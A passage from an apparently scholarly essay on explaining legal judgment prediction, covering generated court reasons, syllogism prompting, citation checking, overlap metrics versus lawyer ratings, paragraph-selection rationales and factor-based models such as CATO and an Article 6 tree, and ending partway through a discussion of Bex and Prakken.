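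One of their cases illustrates the value of such reasons. The defendant set fire to some alcohol in a tea jar and threw it at a man he had quarrelled with, causing minor burns. The court convicted him of intentional injury and sentenced him to 8 months. The model predicted the article on arson and a sentence of 36 months, and generated a court view that he had deliberately set a fire and endangered public safety. Huang and colleagues then replaced the article with the correct one and let the model continue. It output intentional injury, a sentence of 6 months and a matching court view.

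The arson text gives some support to the case for written reasons. A defence lawyer could point out on appeal that nothing in the facts shows a danger to the public, whereas "arson, 36 months" alone would be harder to attack. But the model produced fluent reasons for both charges, so fluent reasons are no evidence that a charge is right, and someone still has to check them against the facts and the law. Whether the reasons show what led the model to its verdict is a separate question.

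### A robbery as a syllogism

A prompted language model can write reasons without any special training. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) uses the legal syllogism, the form of argument that law students learn first. The major premise is the law, the minor premise is the facts, and the conclusion is the judgment. The prompt explains this structure in one sentence, gives the case, and asks the model to use the syllogism to reach a judgment.

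In their example, A and B quarrel. A kicks B to the ground and, using coercion, takes B's phone, which is worth 840 yuan. When Jiang and Yang asked GPT-3 to think step by step, it listed the kick and the taking as separate acts and concluded that A had committed theft and assault. With the syllogism prompt, the answer was in substance:

- **Major premise:** under the Criminal Law, robbery carries three to ten years in prison.
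- **Minor premise:** A kicked B to the ground and used coercion to take a phone worth 840 yuan.
- **Conclusion:** A committed robbery.

Stating the rule first seems to help the model pick out the facts that matter and treat them as one offence. In a theft case, the step-by-step prompt led the model to convict the defendant of "theft and surrender" because he had turned himself in.

Jiang and Yang tested the prompts on 800 Chinese cases, 100 for each of eight common charges. GPT-3 named the right charge in 68.5% of cases with the syllogism, 64.5% with no special instruction and 58.75% with the step-by-step prompt. They had picked charges on which the model already did fairly well. On a much larger test set, it was right only about 30% of the time without the syllogism. Its errors were often wrong names for the offence, such as "drunk driving" for "dangerous driving". GPT-3 is out of date,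 so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

In one robbery case, the model reached the right verdict but cited Article 266 of the Criminal Law instead of Article 263, the robbery provision. In another case, it wrongly used as its major premise the claim that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury. Jiang and Yang scored only the charge, so they counted the robbery answer as a complete success. An evaluation of the written reasons would have marked it down for citing the wrong article.

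An argument in this form can also leave out the disputed point. In K.I.'s case, a model could write that Article 5 § 4 requires a speedy review, that his appeals took 49 and 79 days, and that Russia therefore breached the article. This skips the question of whether the translation agency's delay counted against Russia, which needs a separate rule to answer.

### Checking the citations

A program can catch a wrong article number. *Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) describes a prototype for Indian law that blocks any answer whose citations it cannot trace. The prototype answers legal questions rather than predicting judgments, but the same check could apply to a predictor's reasons.

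Bose used a language model to break past judgments into issues, rules, cited cases and outcomes, and stored these in a database that records the links between them. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant cases and a language model drafts an answer that cites them. A separate program then checks whether each cited case is in the database, whether a later case overruled it, whether it conflicts with another cited case, and whether the statute is still in force. If a citation is missing or out of date, the model gets two chances to revise. If the problem remains, the system declines to answer. If two cited cases conflict, the system reports the conflict without choosing between them.

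In Bose's worked example, someone whose bail application has failed asks whether they can apply again. The draft answer, which cites a 2004 Supreme Court case, is that they can go to the High Court but need fresh grounds or changed circumstances. The program finds the case, finds no later case overruling it, and approves the answer.

The trial was tiny, with a database of 51 judgments and ten test questions. Seven questions timed out on an ordinary computer, two ended without a usable answer, and one produced two citations, both real. In a separate test, the program accepted eight real case names and rejected two invented ones.

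Bose says that approval means only that the citations hold up within the database, not that the answer is correct in law. In Bose's formal definition, a claim is valid only if a chain of links in the database supports every part of it. But the checks in the bail example confirm only that the case and the statute exist and are still good law, so a real case cited for something it never decided would pass them.

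### Why overlap with the judgment is a poor score

Researchers often score generated reasons by comparing them with a reference text taken from the real judgment. The most common scores count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words that appear in both texts, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and BLEU counts short sequences in a similar way. Suppose the reference is "The delay in deciding his appeals breached Article 5". Two generated sentences would score as follows, where 1 is a perfect match:

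| Generated sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The delay in deciding his appeals never breached Article 5 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Russian courts took too long to review K.I.'s detention | 0 | 0 |

The first sentence gets the law backwards but scores almost perfectly, while the second gives much the same ground as the reference and scores nothing. The contrast is rarely so stark in real texts, which are longer, but a text still scores higher for using the court's vocabulary, whether or not its argument is right. This scoring also treats one text as the only good answer, although two judges can properly reach the same result on different grounds. *ShiZhi* adds a check that the correct charge appears in the text, but this tests the outcome, not the reasons for it. Bose rejects ROUGE and BLEU for a similar reason, arguing that a well-worded answer that cites a non-existent case is worse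 than a clumsy one with real citations.

The Indian PredEx project shows that word overlap can be a misleading measure of an explanation's quality. In *Legal Judgment Reimagined*, Nigam, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, to predict the outcome of a case and explain it. Fine-tuning raised the model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the passages the law students had marked, from 0.32 to 0.50. But when legal experts, including one of the paper's authors, rated 50 explanations from each version on a scale of 1 to 5, the average fell from 3.06 to 2.84. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers broke off early or repeated themselves.

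A drop of 0.22 on 50 cases may be chance, but it does not support the improvement in ROUGE scores. The ratings are also a little worrying. When asked to predict and explain, both versions were right only 50% to 52% of the time, on a test set split evenly between successful and failed appeals. The experts still gave nearly a third of the explanations a 4 or 5, where 4 means comparable to the reference.

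*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) describes a harder version of the task, in which the model receives only the facts. FactLegalLlama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, first predicts the outcome and then explains it. Its predictions were right about 54% of the time, compared with up to 61% for XLNet, an older kind of classifier that gives no reasons. Fine-tuning raised the ROUGE-1 score of its explanations from 0.28 to 0.34. The paper reports no ratings by lawyers, so the gain could reflect better reasons or just more familiar wording.

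### What three advocates thought

Nair and Anish (2026) asked practising lawyers the question in *Vichara*, which presents a six-stage system of the same name for Indian appeals. The system labels each sentence of the case document with a role such as fact, argument, precedent or ruling. It identifies the parties and what the appellant wants, lists each earlier decision and who made it, and summarises the present court's ruling. It predicts the outcome by comparing that ruling with what the appellant asked for. Finally, it writes an explanation under the fixed headings of facts, issues, law, reasoning and conclusion.

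Nair and Anish ran the system with four language models. Three advocates with seven to eight years' experience each rated 25 explanations per model from 1 to 5 on clarity (how readable and well organised the explanation was), linking (how well it connected the facts and legal reasoning to the predicted outcome) and usefulness (its practical value to a lawyer). The last column gives each model's overlap score on the PredEx cases.

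| Language model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 0.386 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 0.358 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 0.321 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 0.387 |

The advocates agreed with one another fairly well. They rated GPT-4o mini far above Qwen, but the two models scored about the same on ROUGE-1, and Qwen scored much higher on BLEU. The models barely differed on BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words. On the PredEx cases, all four scored between 0.81 and 0.83.

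These are high marks for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so prose quality is probably not what limits current systems. Volokh's writing competition no longer looks far-fetched. But Vichara's input included the court's own ruling, which gave it a large advantage over anyone trying to predict a case and made its task closer to summarising a judgment than to writing one.

The advocates' criteria are a bigger problem for the view that good reasons are enough. None of the three directly measures whether the reasons are right in law, and linking measures only how well they support the *predicted* outcome. GPT-4o mini's predictions were wrong in nearly one case in five, so if the 25 cases were typical, about five of its explanations supported the wrong result. Yet linking averaged 4.96 over 75 ratings, so at most three of those ratings were below 5. The advocates would then have given full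 marks for linking to most of the explanations for wrong predictions.

They would have been following their instructions, since a wrong judgment can be well argued. To measure legal soundness, researchers could have the model write reasons for both outcomes of the same appeal, remove the court's ruling from the file, and ask lawyers which set of reasons should win.

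## The case for models whose reasons are part of the calculation

A language model can write good reasons for a prediction that it reached in some other way, and highlights computed after a prediction can misrepresent how the model made it. Neither problem would arise if the model calculated its prediction from the reasons it gives. Rudin (2018) therefore argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models, which people can follow directly, instead of black boxes with explanations attached.

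Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a trade secret. She usually uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The imitation must be wrong about some cases, because a perfect one could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10% of the time, and a reader cannot tell which cases it gets wrong.

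A formula that closely imitates a model may still work differently from it. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the risk score in *Loomis*, with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a score based on them could produce a similar pattern.

This argument works well against LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. It works less well against occlusion, because a drop in probability after a deletion is a fact about the model. But another of Rudin's objections does apply to occlusion. Highlights show which part of the input mattered, but not what the model did with it. In one of her examples, the highlights on a photograph of a dog look almost the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse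 flute". K.I.'s lawyer might learn that the paragraph on his refugee claim mattered, but not whether the model treated it as evidence of danger or just as a sign of an extradition case.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Many researchers believe that interpretable models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful features. Her best-known example is a set of three rules that predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

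- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. A machine-learning algorithm found them by looking for the list of rules that minimises

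share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a fourth rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Short models also make omissions easier to notice and typing errors less likely. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could see the three rules would notice the omission at once. If staff mistype 1% of the answers on a 130-question form, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake.

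Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expert labour, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them.

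Rudin's claim about accuracy does not apply directly to judgment prediction, because case files are text, not tables. Someone would have to turn the sixteen paragraphs of arrests and appeals in K.I.'s case into features such as "the courts reviewed his detention promptly" before anyone could write three rules for it. Rudin thinks that some interpretability is possible without a loss of accuracy even for images, where deep learning has a large advantage. Researchers in law have tried something similar for text by having a model select paragraphs, answer legal questions or weigh legal factors before it predicts.

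### Selecting paragraphs first

The Strasbourg model of Chalkidis and colleagues, which picked three paragraphs in K.I.'s case, selects its grounds and then predicts from them. It is a hierarchical BERT with an extra step. Once the second network has adjusted each paragraph's numbers in the light of the others, the model gives every paragraph a score between 0 and 1. A paragraph that scores above 0.5 gets a mask value z of 1, and the rest get 0. The model then combines them:

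case = max(z₁P₁, z₂P₂, …, z_N P_N)

Pᵢ is the list of numbers for paragraph i. Multiplying by 0 blanks out an unselected paragraph, and "max" takes the largest remaining value at each position in the lists. The final layer turns the result into a probability for each of 40 articles.

A mask alone does not produce a short rationale. When Chalkidis and colleagues trained the model only to predict well, it kept about 90% of the paragraphs, so they added penalties, called losses, that training minimizes along with the prediction error.

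**Sparsity** controls how much the model selects:

L_s = | T − (1/N) Σ zᵢ |

T is the target share of paragraphs, set at 0.3 because Strasbourg judges refer back to roughly that share of the facts when they assess a case. For K.I., the model selected 3 of 16 paragraphs, or 0.19, so the penalty is 0.11. This loss pushes the model towards the same proportion in every case, whether or not that suits the facts. In *Knežević v. Croatia*, a case about repeated extensions of detention, a lawyer marked 10 of the 15 paragraphs as relevant and the model selected 5.

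**Comprehensiveness**, as a loss, discourages the model from leaving useful evidence behind. The model predicts once from the selected paragraphs and once from the others. The original version, by Yu and colleagues in 2019, is

L_g = max(L_p − L_pᶜ + h, 0)

L_p is the prediction error with the selected paragraphs, and L_pᶜ is the error with the remaining ones. The penalty is zero when L_pᶜ exceeds L_p by at least the margin h. A sensible h is hard to choose for 40 articles at once, because the error has no upper limit and some articles are much easier to predict than others. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore tried replacing the errors with probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. They also tried a version without a margin, which penalises the model if its combined numerical representation of the selected paragraphs resembles that of the rest.

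**Singularity** is their own addition. Beating the leftover paragraphs is a fairly low bar. If the facts support three articles and the selected paragraphs cover only two of them, the selection may still predict better than the remainder. So the new loss compares the model's selection Z with a random selection Zʳ, redrawn for each case in every round of training:

L_r = γ × L_g(Z, Zʳ), where γ = 1 − cos(Zʳ, Z)

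The factor γ shrinks the penalty when the two selections overlap, because similar selections should give similar results. In the version that worked best, L_g compares the probabilities that the two selections produce. The model's selection should give a higher probability than the random one for each article the applicant alleged, and a lower probability for every other article.

The training set had about 9,000 cases and the test set had another 1,000. The first three columns of figures below are micro-F1 scores out of 100, which combine the results for all articles into one number. The last column covers the 50 cases with an expert rationale. For a case in which the lawyer marked ten paragraphs, it shows the percentage of the model's ten highest-ranked paragraphs that the lawyer also marked.

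| Training | Whole text | Selected paragraphs only | Other paragraphs only | Match with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 73.7 | – | – | – |
| Sparsity | 73.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 51.9 |
| Sparsity and original comprehensiveness | 72.8 | 68.1 | 59.0 | 48.9 |
| Sparsity and revised comprehensiveness | 72.6 | 69.8 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| Sparsity and singularity | 72.8 | 70.5 | 55.9 | 53.6 |
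| Supervision from the judges' own references | 73.1 | 69.2 | 56.7 | 51.4 |
| Random choice | 30.8 | – | – | 35.1 |

The singularity model was only slightly less accurate than the model that used every paragraph. It scored 70.5, about three points lower, using less than a third of the paragraphs. It also had the best faithfulness scores, with a sufficiency gap of 0.040 and a comprehensiveness of 0.204. These results give some support to Rudin, although the model predicted allegations, not the Court's findings.

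The match with the lawyer is less impressive, though well above chance. Nearly half of the top-ranked paragraphs were ones the lawyer had not marked. The models tended to pick mentions of health problems as support for an Article 3 allegation and mentions of appeals as support for Article 5, even without concrete evidence of a breach. The 50 cases were also relatively favourable, limited to four articles that depend heavily on the facts. Only one lawyer marked them, and another might have marked different paragraphs. The singularity loss may not have helped much here either, since its lead of 1.7 points over sparsity alone is smaller than the variation between training runs.

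### How the unselected paragraphs get through

A paragraph that the model drops can still affect its prediction. The final layer receives only the selected paragraphs, but the model mixes information between paragraphs *before* it applies the mask. Suppose it keeps the paragraph on K.I.'s refugee claim and drops the ones on his slow appeals. The numbers for the refugee paragraph may already contain some information about the delay, and a reader would then wrongly conclude that the delay had no influence. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks are probable in all their models.

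Information can also pass through the choice of paragraphs. The selecting step uses the whole text, so in principle it could keep the paragraph with K.I.'s year of birth whenever the full facts point to Article 3, and the final layer could learn to associate that paragraph with Article 3. The rationale would then only encode a conclusion that the selecting step had already reached. The losses make this less likely but do not rule it out.

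In 2020, Jain and colleagues proposed a stricter design in which a separate predictor receives only the selected text. This stops the predictor from drawing directly on the rest of the text, but the choice of paragraphs can still encode the outcome. Nobody could follow what the predictor does with those paragraphs either, so by Rudin's standard it would still be a black box.

The fourth column of the table gives a further reason for caution. Predictions made from the paragraphs that the singularity model left out still scored 55.9, far above the 30.8 of random guessing. A litigant therefore can't assume that an unselected paragraph was irrelevant to the prediction, or that correcting a selected one would change the prediction.

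### Answering questions before choosing a charge

A model can also reduce the case to answers that a lawyer would recognise. *Iteratively Questioning and Answering for Interpretable Legal Judgment Prediction* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system, QAjudge, for criminal cases. A Question Net picks a question from a fixed list, and an Answer Net answers it from the facts. After several rounds, a Predict Net predicts the judgment from the answers.

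In the robbery of the 840-yuan phone, one question might be whether the defendant took someone else's property, and another whether he used force or threats. These questions are illustrations, not items from QAjudge's list. Yes to both points to robbery, and yes to only the first points to theft. A defence lawyer could accept the first answer, dispute the second and show how correcting it changes the predicted charge, without needing to understand how the network processes language.

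The Question Net learns by trial and error. Its reward depends partly on asking few questions, so it learns to skip unhelpful ones. In the code that Zhong and colleagues published, the developer fixes the list of questions and the number allowed per case, and trains the Predict Net separately. The design follows the presumption of innocence and a principle they call "elemental trial", which requires the elements of an offence to be established one by one.

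Zhong and colleagues found that QAjudge performed about as well as the best predictors of the time on several sets of real cases. This fits Rudin's view that little accuracy is lost once the features are meaningful. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) classifies the question chain as an "introspection" explanation, which shows how the model arrived at its result, and generated court views as a "justification". But the chain shows only part of the calculation. The Answer Net is an ordinary neural network, and if it answers "yes" to the question about force, the chain doesn't show why.

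Recent language models can follow a similar sequence in writing. *JPO* (2026) describes a model trained to work through the facts, statute, charge and sentence in order, with rewards for legal correctness, completeness and consistency between steps. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses a prompt with ordered questions about Article 10, the right to freedom of expression. The model must first decide whether the state interfered with someone's expression or failed in a duty to protect it. If neither is true, it must predict no violation and stop. If the state did interfere, the model checks whether the interference had a proper basis in law and a legitimate aim. If either is missing, it must predict a violation and skip the next step.

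These sequences resemble the way lawyers work, but they give a weaker guarantee than QAjudge that the prediction depends on the answers, because QAjudge's Predict Net works from those answers. A prompted model still has the entire case in its input when it generates the final prediction, so it can answer each question carefully and then base its prediction on something else.

### Legal factors

The oldest approach to explanation by construction dates from the 1980s. Rissland and Ashley's HYPO program generated arguments about American trade secret disputes by comparing them with past cases. Its successor, Aleven and Ashley's CATO, described each case with legal factors, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26, including the defendant having signed a non-disclosure agreement, which helps the plaintiff,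 and the plaintiff having revealed the information to outsiders, which helps the defendant.

In this approach, a case is just a set of factors and a winner. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, give the formal rules for comparing two cases. A *distinction* is a difference that weakens the precedent as a guide to the new case. There are two kinds:

- a factor that favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case
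- a factor that favours the precedent's loser and is present only in the new case

If there are no distinctions, the new case is at least as strong for the side that won before, and that side should win again.

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, an Alabama case from 1987, can serve as the precedent. The court was willing to protect a secret that the plaintiff had taken steps to guard, even though competitors could have worked it out for themselves. Reduced to those two factors, it can be compared with two invented disputes:

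| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mason*, simplified | Security measures | Could be reverse-engineered | Plaintiff won |
| New case 1 | Security measures, non-disclosure agreement | Could be reverse-engineered | Plaintiff should win |
| New case 2 | Security measures | Could be reverse-engineered, revealed to outsiders | *Mason* does not settle it |

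New case 1 has no distinctions, because the only new factor helps the plaintiff. In new case 2, the disclosure to outsiders is a distinction, and the defendant can argue that *Mason* would have been decided the other way if it had included that fact. The plaintiff might respond that the outsiders had to keep the information confidential, which is another factor on CATO's list.

The explanation of new case 1 would be that security measures outweighed possible reverse engineering in *Mason* and that nothing new favours the defendant. That explanation is also the whole calculation, so nothing else in the file affects the result, and anyone can add or remove a factor to see whether the result changes. Such a comparison takes only a few lines of code.

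### Forty cases on the right to a fair trial

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, built a factor model for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights invoke this article more than any other. The model is a tree that starts from yes-or-no questions about the facts, such as whether the authorities kept the defendant from seeing a lawyer. The answers determine which factors are present, the factors determine how the legal issues are resolved, and the issues determine the outcome.

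Each point in the tree has its own rule, which depends only on the points directly below it. The rule for a "fair and public" hearing, for instance, requires six things:

- the case took a reasonable time
- the tribunal was independent and impartial
- the hearing was public
- the two sides had equal opportunities to present their case
- the applicant had access to a court
- the law was sufficiently certain

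If any one of them fails, the hearing fails too. The program prints the result at every point, and this printout is the explanation. When the law changes, a lawyer can edit only the affected rule, whereas a machine-learning model needs retraining on new cases that may not exist yet.

Collenette and colleagues tested the program on 40 cases and got 97% right. Ten of these cases had already been used to test an earlier version. Of the 30 new ones, the program classified all 15 non-violations and 14 of the 15 violations correctly. Collenette and colleagues compare their results with those of the text classifier that Aletras and colleagues published in 2016, which was right in 84% of 80 Article 6 cases.

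The comparison favors the factor model. Collenette and colleagues read the judgments and entered the factors by hand, while the classifier had to work from raw text. A judgment normally contains the Court's own findings on questions like access to a lawyer, and once a person has extracted those findings, most of the prediction is done. So the 97% shows that the tree represents the law of Article 6 well, but it gives little idea of how well the program would forecast a pending case. With only 40 cases, the true figure could also be several percentage points lower.

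These models take considerable work, because a legal expert has to help build the tree for every new area of law and somebody has to describe each case. The input for one case, *Marguš v. Croatia*, lists 30 factors as present. Collenette and colleagues reply that somebody has to draft the facts for a machine-learning system too, and that answering structured questions takes a trial judge no more effort. That may be true for a court that uses such a system from the start, but it does not help with the thousands of past cases for which only text exists.

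Their program got one case wrong, *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, because they had mistakenly marked one factor as present. Without that factor, the program would have been right. They found the cause easily, which is reassuring and would have been much harder with a hierarchical BERT. But it is a concern that one wrong entry out of dozens reversed the prediction.

Collenette and colleagues also built a version that advises whether an application is admissible, and asked 14 Strasbourg lawyers what they thought of it. Most thought its explanations justified its recommendations. One lawyer wanted it to cite the leading cases, which the tree could do if each rule included a reference to its source.

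### Who decides which factors are present?

The main objection to factor models is that someone else must do the hardest part, which is deciding which factors apply. Parties fight, for example, over whether a plaintiff's information "could be reverse-engineered". In *Technicon Data Systems v. Curtis 1000*, an attempt to reproduce the information had taken more than two thousand hours and still not yielded a fully working product, and the court concluded that the secret was not readily ascertainable. A program that is given the answer as a yes-or-no input does not resolve that legal question itself.

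K.I.'s case would raise the same difficulty. A factor model of Article 5 § 4 might include questions about how long the appeals took and whether the state was responsible for the delay. The length is a matter of arithmetic, but responsibility was the disputed point about the translation agency, which the judges had to argue. If nobody had thought to include a question about responsibility, the model could not represent the dispute.

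This is a strong objection to the claim that factor models predict judgments by themselves, but a weaker one to their explanations. K.I.'s lawyer would much rather argue about one box marked "delay not attributable to the state" than about a probability of 0.30, and the program would show at once what difference the box makes. The parties can then see which factor they disagree about, although the model cannot resolve the disagreement.

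The objection about labour may be easier to meet, because software could identify the factors in each case. For *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) had people annotate Strasbourg cases, then trained BERT-type language models to identify the factors. Researchers can now skip the training and prompt a language model with definitions of the factors.

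Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested language models on passages much simpler than real judgments. A language model wrote the passages, each two to four sentences long and built around one of CATO's factors. Language models then labelled them, and Zhang and Ashley kept only the passages where the label matched the intended factor. A human check confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages, but it covered only those that had been kept. Zhang and Ashley also looked for signs of the factors in the models' internal numbers. Even a simple program that counts words and pairs of words could identify the factor in a passage almost perfectly. A real judgment is long, mixes many factors and records what each side claimed as well as what the court accepted.

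*Whose Alignment?* (2026) is closer to a realistic test. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, coded 1,000 Strasbourg decisions on Article 6, half of which found a violation. It recorded 45 yes-or-no features on matters such as delay, access to counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. A simple formula then gave each feature a fixed weight and added them up. Given one violation and one non-violation, the formula would rank the violation higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

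That accuracy is far below the near-perfect record of the hand-coded tree. Automatic coding may explain only part of the gap, since the two studies used different features and cases, and a weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "one failure makes the hearing unfair". Still, the version of Rudin's proposal that a court could realistically run on thousands of cases has modest accuracy.

Language models seem better suited to finding factors than to reasoning with them, at least on the 2025 evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave six models pairs of invented trade secret cases with the factors already listed. All six found every distinction. The researchers then asked for the *significant* distinctions, those that the other side cannot explain away by pointing to a fact that serves the same purpose. For example, a missing non-disclosure agreement matters less if the defendant knew that the information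 was confidential. The five models that reason step by step before answering got the full set right in only 11% to 34% of cases, and the sixth never did. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one for this step, because the ordinary program that produced the correct answers applies the rules without error.

A language model should therefore propose the factors, and a program with explicit rules should draw the conclusion. Some recent systems give up the advantage of explicit rules. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses a language model to extract factors and judge which ones cause which. It uses the resulting causal diagram only to steer the attention weights of a conventional text model, so the factors are only part of the basis for the prediction. *RLJP* (2025) stays closer to the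 older idea. It builds explicit rules from factors that language models extract from similar past cases, and analyses the new facts against those rules.

Even the better division needs very accurate labels. If a language model matched the 98.6% agreement in Zhang and Ashley's check on real judgments, and its mistakes were independent, it would get every factor right in a 30-factor case only about 65% of the time. Most mistakes would not change the outcome, but the one in *Karanović* did. Rudin's complaint about typing errors in COMPAS applies here too, but a lawyer who knows the case can check thirty plain answers and correct them before anyone relies on the result.

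## The case for relying on something other than explanations

People who propose highlights, written reasons or factor models assume that explanations protect the parties. Some critics would judge a predictor by how often it is right, without requiring explanations. Others would keep predictors out of judges' decisions, even with explanations.

### Judging a predictor by its results

Medicine often judges a treatment by its results alone, and a patient is safer with a treatment that has passed a good trial than with one that only has a good explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing theories. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until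 clinical trials proved them wrong.

A court could run a similar trial of a predictor. It would first define the task, such as forecasting breaches of Article 5 from the summaries that the European Court of Human Rights sends to governments. The developer would submit sealed predictions for pending cases, and the court would compare them with the eventual judgments. It would then publish the error rates for each type of applicant and each country, alongside those of experienced lawyers who had forecast the same cases. Nobody could use the predictor for any other task, and the court would repeat the trial regularly.

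A table of error rates for each group of applicants could protect K.I. better than an explanation would. Suppose the predictor consistently underrates the chances of applicants who are resisting extradition. His lawyer might see three sensible paragraphs highlighted and suspect nothing, while the table would show the pattern. But the error rates are only precise if each group has many cases. If a predictor is right in 80 of 100 test cases, its true accuracy could easily be 8 percentage points higher or lower. With 1,000 cases the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, but few groups of applicants are that large.

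*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because automated systems can hardly satisfy people's reasons for wanting explanations. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write those considerations down as rules and would not need machine learning.

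The dilemma is less severe in law than it sounds, because a lawyer can know that nationality should not affect a pension dispute without being able to list everything that should. Robbins also thinks that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. That is a good reason not to demand explanations from every trivial program, but it gives little support for dropping them in court, where the decision may be to detain or expel someone.

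### Do judges meet the standard themselves?

A Wisconsin assistant attorney general, Christine Remington, defended opaque sentencing algorithms by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) develops this into an argument about double standards. Hunches and first impressions drive many human decisions, and people often leave them out when they give their reasons afterwards. A loan officer may favour an applicant for being well dressed but sincerely cite the applicant's finances. Research reported in *The Psychologist* found that people overrate how well they understand other people's decisions, which supports part of this argument.

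Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain behaviour. A physical explanation of a chess computer would describe its circuits, a design explanation would describe its program, and an "intentional" explanation would say that it moved its queen because it "wanted" to avoid losing it. Judges give intentional explanations, which cite beliefs and aims, and nobody asks them for more. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should ask the same of algorithms. They support a right to an explanation of which factors mattered or what change would have altered the result, rather than of the system's inner workings.

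Zerilli and colleagues mainly object to the kind of rule that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such a rule would keep better tools out of the fields that most need them, by holding the tools to a standard that the people working in those fields cannot meet.

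Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a double standard can be justified. Their first example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A sensor failed and sent a false reading of the plane's angle, and the stability software, which relied heavily on that sensor, pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. This doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know that a single faulty sensor could produce that "belief". People also choose how to build software, and can rebuild it far more easily than they can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for the software's decisions and should examine it more closely.

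Their other argument is that some models have nothing resembling a reason to report. A neural network may rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. It may be true that the network would have found a dog in the picture if one pixel had been blue, but this doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs. An approximate translation into familiar terms may misrepresent the model, and nobody can check it if the original quantity has no meaning for people.

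Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human minds are opaque in ways that are fairly stable and similar across people, so institutions have learned what to guard against. Models vary with their data and design, and can go wrong in new ways. A Strasbourg judge may well have prejudices about migrants, but no judge would decide a case, as a model might, because its facts section contained the word "represented".

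Hill's reply seems the strongest for judgment predictors. It also identifies a weakness in performance testing, which can reveal a model's strange behavior only if the test cases happen to expose it or somebody thinks to look for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh's Boeing example, however, supports giving investigators access, because the engineers, not the passengers, needed the design explanation. A litigant's claim to a personal explanation needs a separate argument, such as the right to contest a decision.

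### What "accurate" means for a judgment

*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) argues that the comparison between judgment prediction and medical diagnosis fails. A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs does the same job as a doctor, and a laboratory can examine the cells to see which was right. A judge decides what the outcome should be, whereas a judgment predictor estimates what a judge will decide. If the judge gets the law wrong and the program predicted that decision, the prediction counts as correct.

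Contested cases make this worse. When seven judges split four to three, the test counts the majority's answer as correct, so a prediction that matches the minority's answer scores zero, just like one based on a misreading of the facts. A change in the law can also turn good predictions into errors. Suppose the Court had always excused delays by outside contractors until K.I.'s case. A predictor trained on the earlier judgments would have predicted no breach of Article 5 § 4, and the test would have counted this as a mistake even though it matched the law at the time.

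Bex and Prakken list three assumptions that anyone must make before applying a test result to future cases:

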